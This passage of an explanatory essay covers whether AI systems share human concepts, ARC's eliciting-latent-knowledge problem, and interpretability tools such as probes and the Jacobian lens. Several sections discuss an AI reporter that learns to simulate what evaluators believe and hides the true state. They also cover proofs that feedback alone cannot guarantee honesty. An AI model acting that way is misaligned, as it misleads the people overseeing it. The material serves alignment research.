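|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | High when visible, low so far when hidden | High for general facts, lower for handling and feel | Mostly evidence |
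| Dogs | High | High | Evidence for text, mostly argument for video |
| Chairs | Medium | High | Evidence for text, argument for video |
| Money | Low | High | Mostly argument |

The concept of a solid object is the strongest candidate for overlap between video models and people. Models trained on children's video can outline visible objects, but current models do much worse with hidden ones, so they share only part of the human concept.

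Text models, by contrast, are weakest on features to do with the senses and movement. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, less close on sensory features, and furthest off on features to do with movement. A language model may therefore represent what a ball is used for more accurately than how it feels to catch one. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

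The concept of a dog should be easy for people and AI models to share, because dogs' common features set them clearly apart from other animals. Language models recover such categories well. The evidence for video is thinner, because the image networks that did best at category boundaries had learned from human labels or captions. Networks trained without labels do match some of the groupings in infants' brains, which is at least consistent with the argument.

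Studdiford and colleagues found that language models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, which seems to point the other way. But they measured similarities within each category, such as whether a lion is closer to a tiger than to a cow, and people themselves disagree a lot about similarities among animals. A model could therefore agree with everyone about which things are animals and still score poorly on this measure.

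It is less certain that models will share people's concept of a chair. A bar stool, a rocking chair and an aeroplane seat look quite different, and the main thing they have in common is that one person can sit on each. A video model might learn this from footage with enough people sitting down, because it would have to predict their bodies too. If the footage showed only empty rooms, the model would be more likely to group a stool with a small table. Language models are trained on many descriptions of what people do with chairs, and their close match with people on furniture supports ranking chairs high for these models.

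Money is even harder to learn by looking. A banknote is a small rectangle of printed paper or plastic, and nothing in its appearance explains why a shopkeeper would exchange a coat for it. Like Wentworth and Lorell's alien who studies a country's laws, a model could in principle infer money from how people behave, but it would need to observe a great many transactions, including some with no visible object. The 2022 study of image networks offers some indirect evidence that such concepts are hard to learn from images. The networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly, and what makes something royal also depends largely on what people do and say. Text models have an obvious advantage here, but none of these studies tested money itself.

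### Latents that models use and people lack

A model can also rely on latents that people don't have, including patterns that people cannot see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that they looked unchanged to a person, but a network misclassified them, for example labelling a dog as a cat. They gave each altered picture the network's wrong label and trained a new network on these pictures alone. Almost all of the labels would have looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns in the altered pictures must therefore have been real clues to what is in a photograph.

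Others are patterns that people could notice but never have. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for such patterns in AlphaZero. They took positions in which AlphaZero strongly preferred one line of play to another, and searched its internal state for a pattern that distinguished the two, treating each pattern they found as a candidate concept.

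They then discarded most of the candidates. They checked that a concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and testing whether it began to choose the right moves in other positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with games between strong human players, and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's play better, to check that the concepts were new to people.

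Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in similar positions, and attempted a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first. Four players are too few to separate the effect of learning a concept from the effect of practice, and the players saw moves rather than a definition, so they may have learned something a little different from what AlphaZero uses. Still, the result suggests that, with help, people could learn some of the latents they lack.

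The study can't show how common such latents are, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. This removed many of the concepts that a grandmaster would be least likely to grasp.

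## Can a shared latent be found inside an AI system?

Suppose an AI system guards a museum's diamond, and its world model contains a latent for the diamond that matches the curator's. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The curator sees a diamond on her monitor and goes home. The AI system has other sensors and a better model of the vault, so its internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The curator can use that information only if she can find it and interpret it correctly.

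The example is adapted from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They describe the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### What people want protected

The curator wants the diamond to be in the vault, not just to appear on her monitor. In his 2020 post *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that most human values are like this. They concern latents such as people, trees and cars, rather than the light that reaches anyone's eyes, and the actual state of those things rather than anyone's estimate of it. For example, people care about the happiness of strangers they will never hear of.

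An AI that learns values from people's reactions can therefore learn the wrong thing. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but do not notice killings that nobody reported. The AI might conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Learning from people's actions has the same weakness, because people act on their estimates of the world. A curator who cares about a diamond and one who cares only about what her monitor shows would both go home after seeing the diamond on the monitor.

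The pointers problem is to work out what a person's latent corresponds to in the world, or in another mind's model of it. Some latents correspond to nothing, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. If an AI adopts the person's world model, it will make the same mistakes, but if it uses its own, that model may contain nothing that matches what the person cares about.

Natural latents would help with part of this. If the diamond is a natural latent for both the curator and the AI, over the same parts, and both make the same predictions about those parts, then each one's version of the latent determines the other's. This guarantees that a translation between the two versions exists, but the curator still has to find the AI's version among the rest of its internal state.

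### Two rules that fit every label

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what it believes, even about things people can't check. An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the AI's internal state, and to train it on answers that people have labelled. The reporter could become a direct translator, which looks up the AI's own latent for the diamond, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would say.

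| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Gone | Present | Present |

If the training examples are all like the first two rows, both rules match every label, just as "green" and "grue" both fit every emerald examined so far. Adding more examples of these kinds doesn't help distinguish the rules. Adding undetected thefts favors the human simulator, because people label them wrongly. If 50 of 10,000 examples are undetected thefts, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,950.

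ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters if their answers are hard to predict or if they change with the AI's internal state. This might favour the direct translator, which uses information that isn't in the camera image. But a reporter could also use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the image. Its answers would then vary without giving any information about the diamond. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

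### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They represent the environment as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects and from information to the decisions that use it. A variable is observable for an agent if an arrow leads directly from it to the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. A variable can therefore be latent for one agent and observable for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so it was latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

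The diamond in the vault is latent for both the curator and the AI, but the AI may be better at inferring where it is. The "latent" in ELK refers to what is latent for the people asking the questions.

Friedl and colleagues also separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most likely. For a variable Y, the answer y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

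P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations)

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model. If the AI gives a 70% chance that the diamond is gone, "gone" is the honest answer even if nobody has touched the diamond. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest answers and truthful answers are the same, so rewarding correct answers looks like a good way to train honesty.

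The trouble is that somebody has to decide which answers are correct. Friedl and colleagues suppose that an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. They call an agent that predicts those guesses an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator. They then prove two results about agents that would earn the best possible score however the environment changed:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. The 50 mislabelled thefts are a case of this.
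- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This assumes that the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well on the training examples.

The second result follows because honesty and simulation earn the same reward throughout training. It implies that training may go wrong, but not how likely this is. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty, and does not mention indifference. The theorem would not apply to a training method that happened to favour direct translators, though its designers would need some reason to believe that it favoured them.

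Developers could also collect more observations, such as readings from a scale under the diamond, or use the AI's internal state as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they suggest research on using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide feedback.

These results assume that the people and the AI have the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Even in this favorable case, where the latent is shared, honesty is hard to guarantee. If the AI had no variable for the diamond, it would be unclear what an honest answer about the diamond would be. The first result also assumes that the AI's answers affect only its reward, which would not hold if the guards acted on them.

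### Looking for the diamond inside the network

According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, researchers most often study what a model knows by asking it in some form. A common alternative is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's internal activity. To train one, the curator could record the AI's activity during thousands of labelled scenes and find the pattern that best separates "present" from "gone".

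But the labels still come from people, so the probe might find the pattern for "someone watching would think the diamond is here". A model trained on human writing has to predict what people believe as well as what is true, so it could easily contain both patterns. The curator could remove the diamond herself, put up a photograph of it and label the scene correctly. That would help separate the two patterns, but only for tricks she had thought of.

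A probe can also recover information that the network never uses, as with V-JEPA 2 and the hidden balls. And a network may have no single pattern for an object. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* compares looking inside a network to reading a compressed file. Researchers can show an image network a ball and see which activity increases, but it becomes difficult to tell which activity represents the ball if the picture contains many things or if several overlapping concepts represent the ball together. A network might represent the diamond through patterns for gems, valuables and things on stands, all of which also respond to other objects.

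### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a method that needs no labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words that a language model can produce. Such a model processes text in layers, and at each position in the text every layer updates a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change to h at one layer affects the final layer's list, at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

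J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Each entry in J shows how much one number in the final list changes, on average, when one number in h changes slightly. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one of them. The model uses a fixed method to turn its final list into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Applying J to h and scoring the result in the same way therefore ranks the words that h tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

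Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

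The researchers split the model's full representation of each concept they studied into a part built from these word patterns and a remainder. The word-pattern part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet when the model had to name an example of a category, swapping in another concept's word-pattern part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

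The model can use the same information without these patterns. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one only while it processed their question about the passage. It then said the passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In another test, the lens showed no numbers when the model had to start new lines at the right width, but numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was.

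One audit closely resembles the case of the stolen diamond. An auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and its reply ignored them without explaining why. While the model was reading the results, the lens revealed an assessment missing from the reply, showing the words "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The last probably came from "prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads.

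However, the lens gives a list of words without showing how they fit together. "Diamond" and "stolen" might appear because the model has inferred that the diamond is stolen, or because it is predicting what the curator fears. So the lens doesn't remove the ambiguity between translating and simulating. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve these word patterns.

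The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's study of its own models, but others have begun to check it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Comparison with ease of access in people

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the word patterns to thoughts that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning, rather than to the brain activity that adjusts their posture. Intuitive latents are similarly easy to name and think with. The model can also use one pattern for several purposes. When the researchers replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern, the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match.

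The model's capacity is limited too. As it read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at any one point. But when it read a list of animals, the lens soon showed many animals that had not yet come up in the list. The model had apparently picked up the category rather than memorised the list.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of human conscious access behind this comparison, find it persuasive in many respects. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues (2026) call the discovery a landmark. But they point out that brains sustain a thought through activity that loops between regions, and a single pass through the model has no direct equivalent. The model also lacks a body and a lasting memory of its own past. Gurnee and colleagues take no position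 on whether the model has experiences.

The comparison with intuitive latents is weakest where it depends on words. Infants keep track of objects before they can name any, and adults can think in images and planned movements, but the lens can find only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. It also shows what a trained model can readily say rather than what was easy to learn. For example, "temperature" presumably has a word pattern just as "dog" does, although people took a long time to distinguish temperature from heat.

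### Whether internal features match human concepts

Researchers can also look for concepts without starting from words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state from a few patterns at a time, chosen from a large set. Researchers call these patterns features and usually choose a name for each by examining the texts that activate it most. These names can be misleading, as with the image network's "animal" dimension, which also responded to cages.

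Some features in language models seem to match familiar concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or desperation. But Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of features lined up with the word patterns, and the rest were mostly about grammar and bookkeeping. This suggests that many of a model's features are not concepts people would find intuitive. The comparison may miss some intuitive concepts, because a concept that takes several words to name has no word pattern of its own.

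Changing a pattern and checking the consequences is a stricter test than naming it. The researchers extended the France and China test to months, animals and numbers, with four questions for each category. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers without these patterns, or its concept of a number may not match the word for it.

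In principle, the same sort of test could show whether a pattern inside the AI represents the diamond or the curator's belief about it. Researchers could change the pattern from "present" to "gone" and see what else the AI then predicts. If the pattern represents the diamond, the AI should predict a lower reading on a scale beneath it. If the pattern represents the curator's belief, the AI should predict that she will call the police, but the predicted reading should stay the same.
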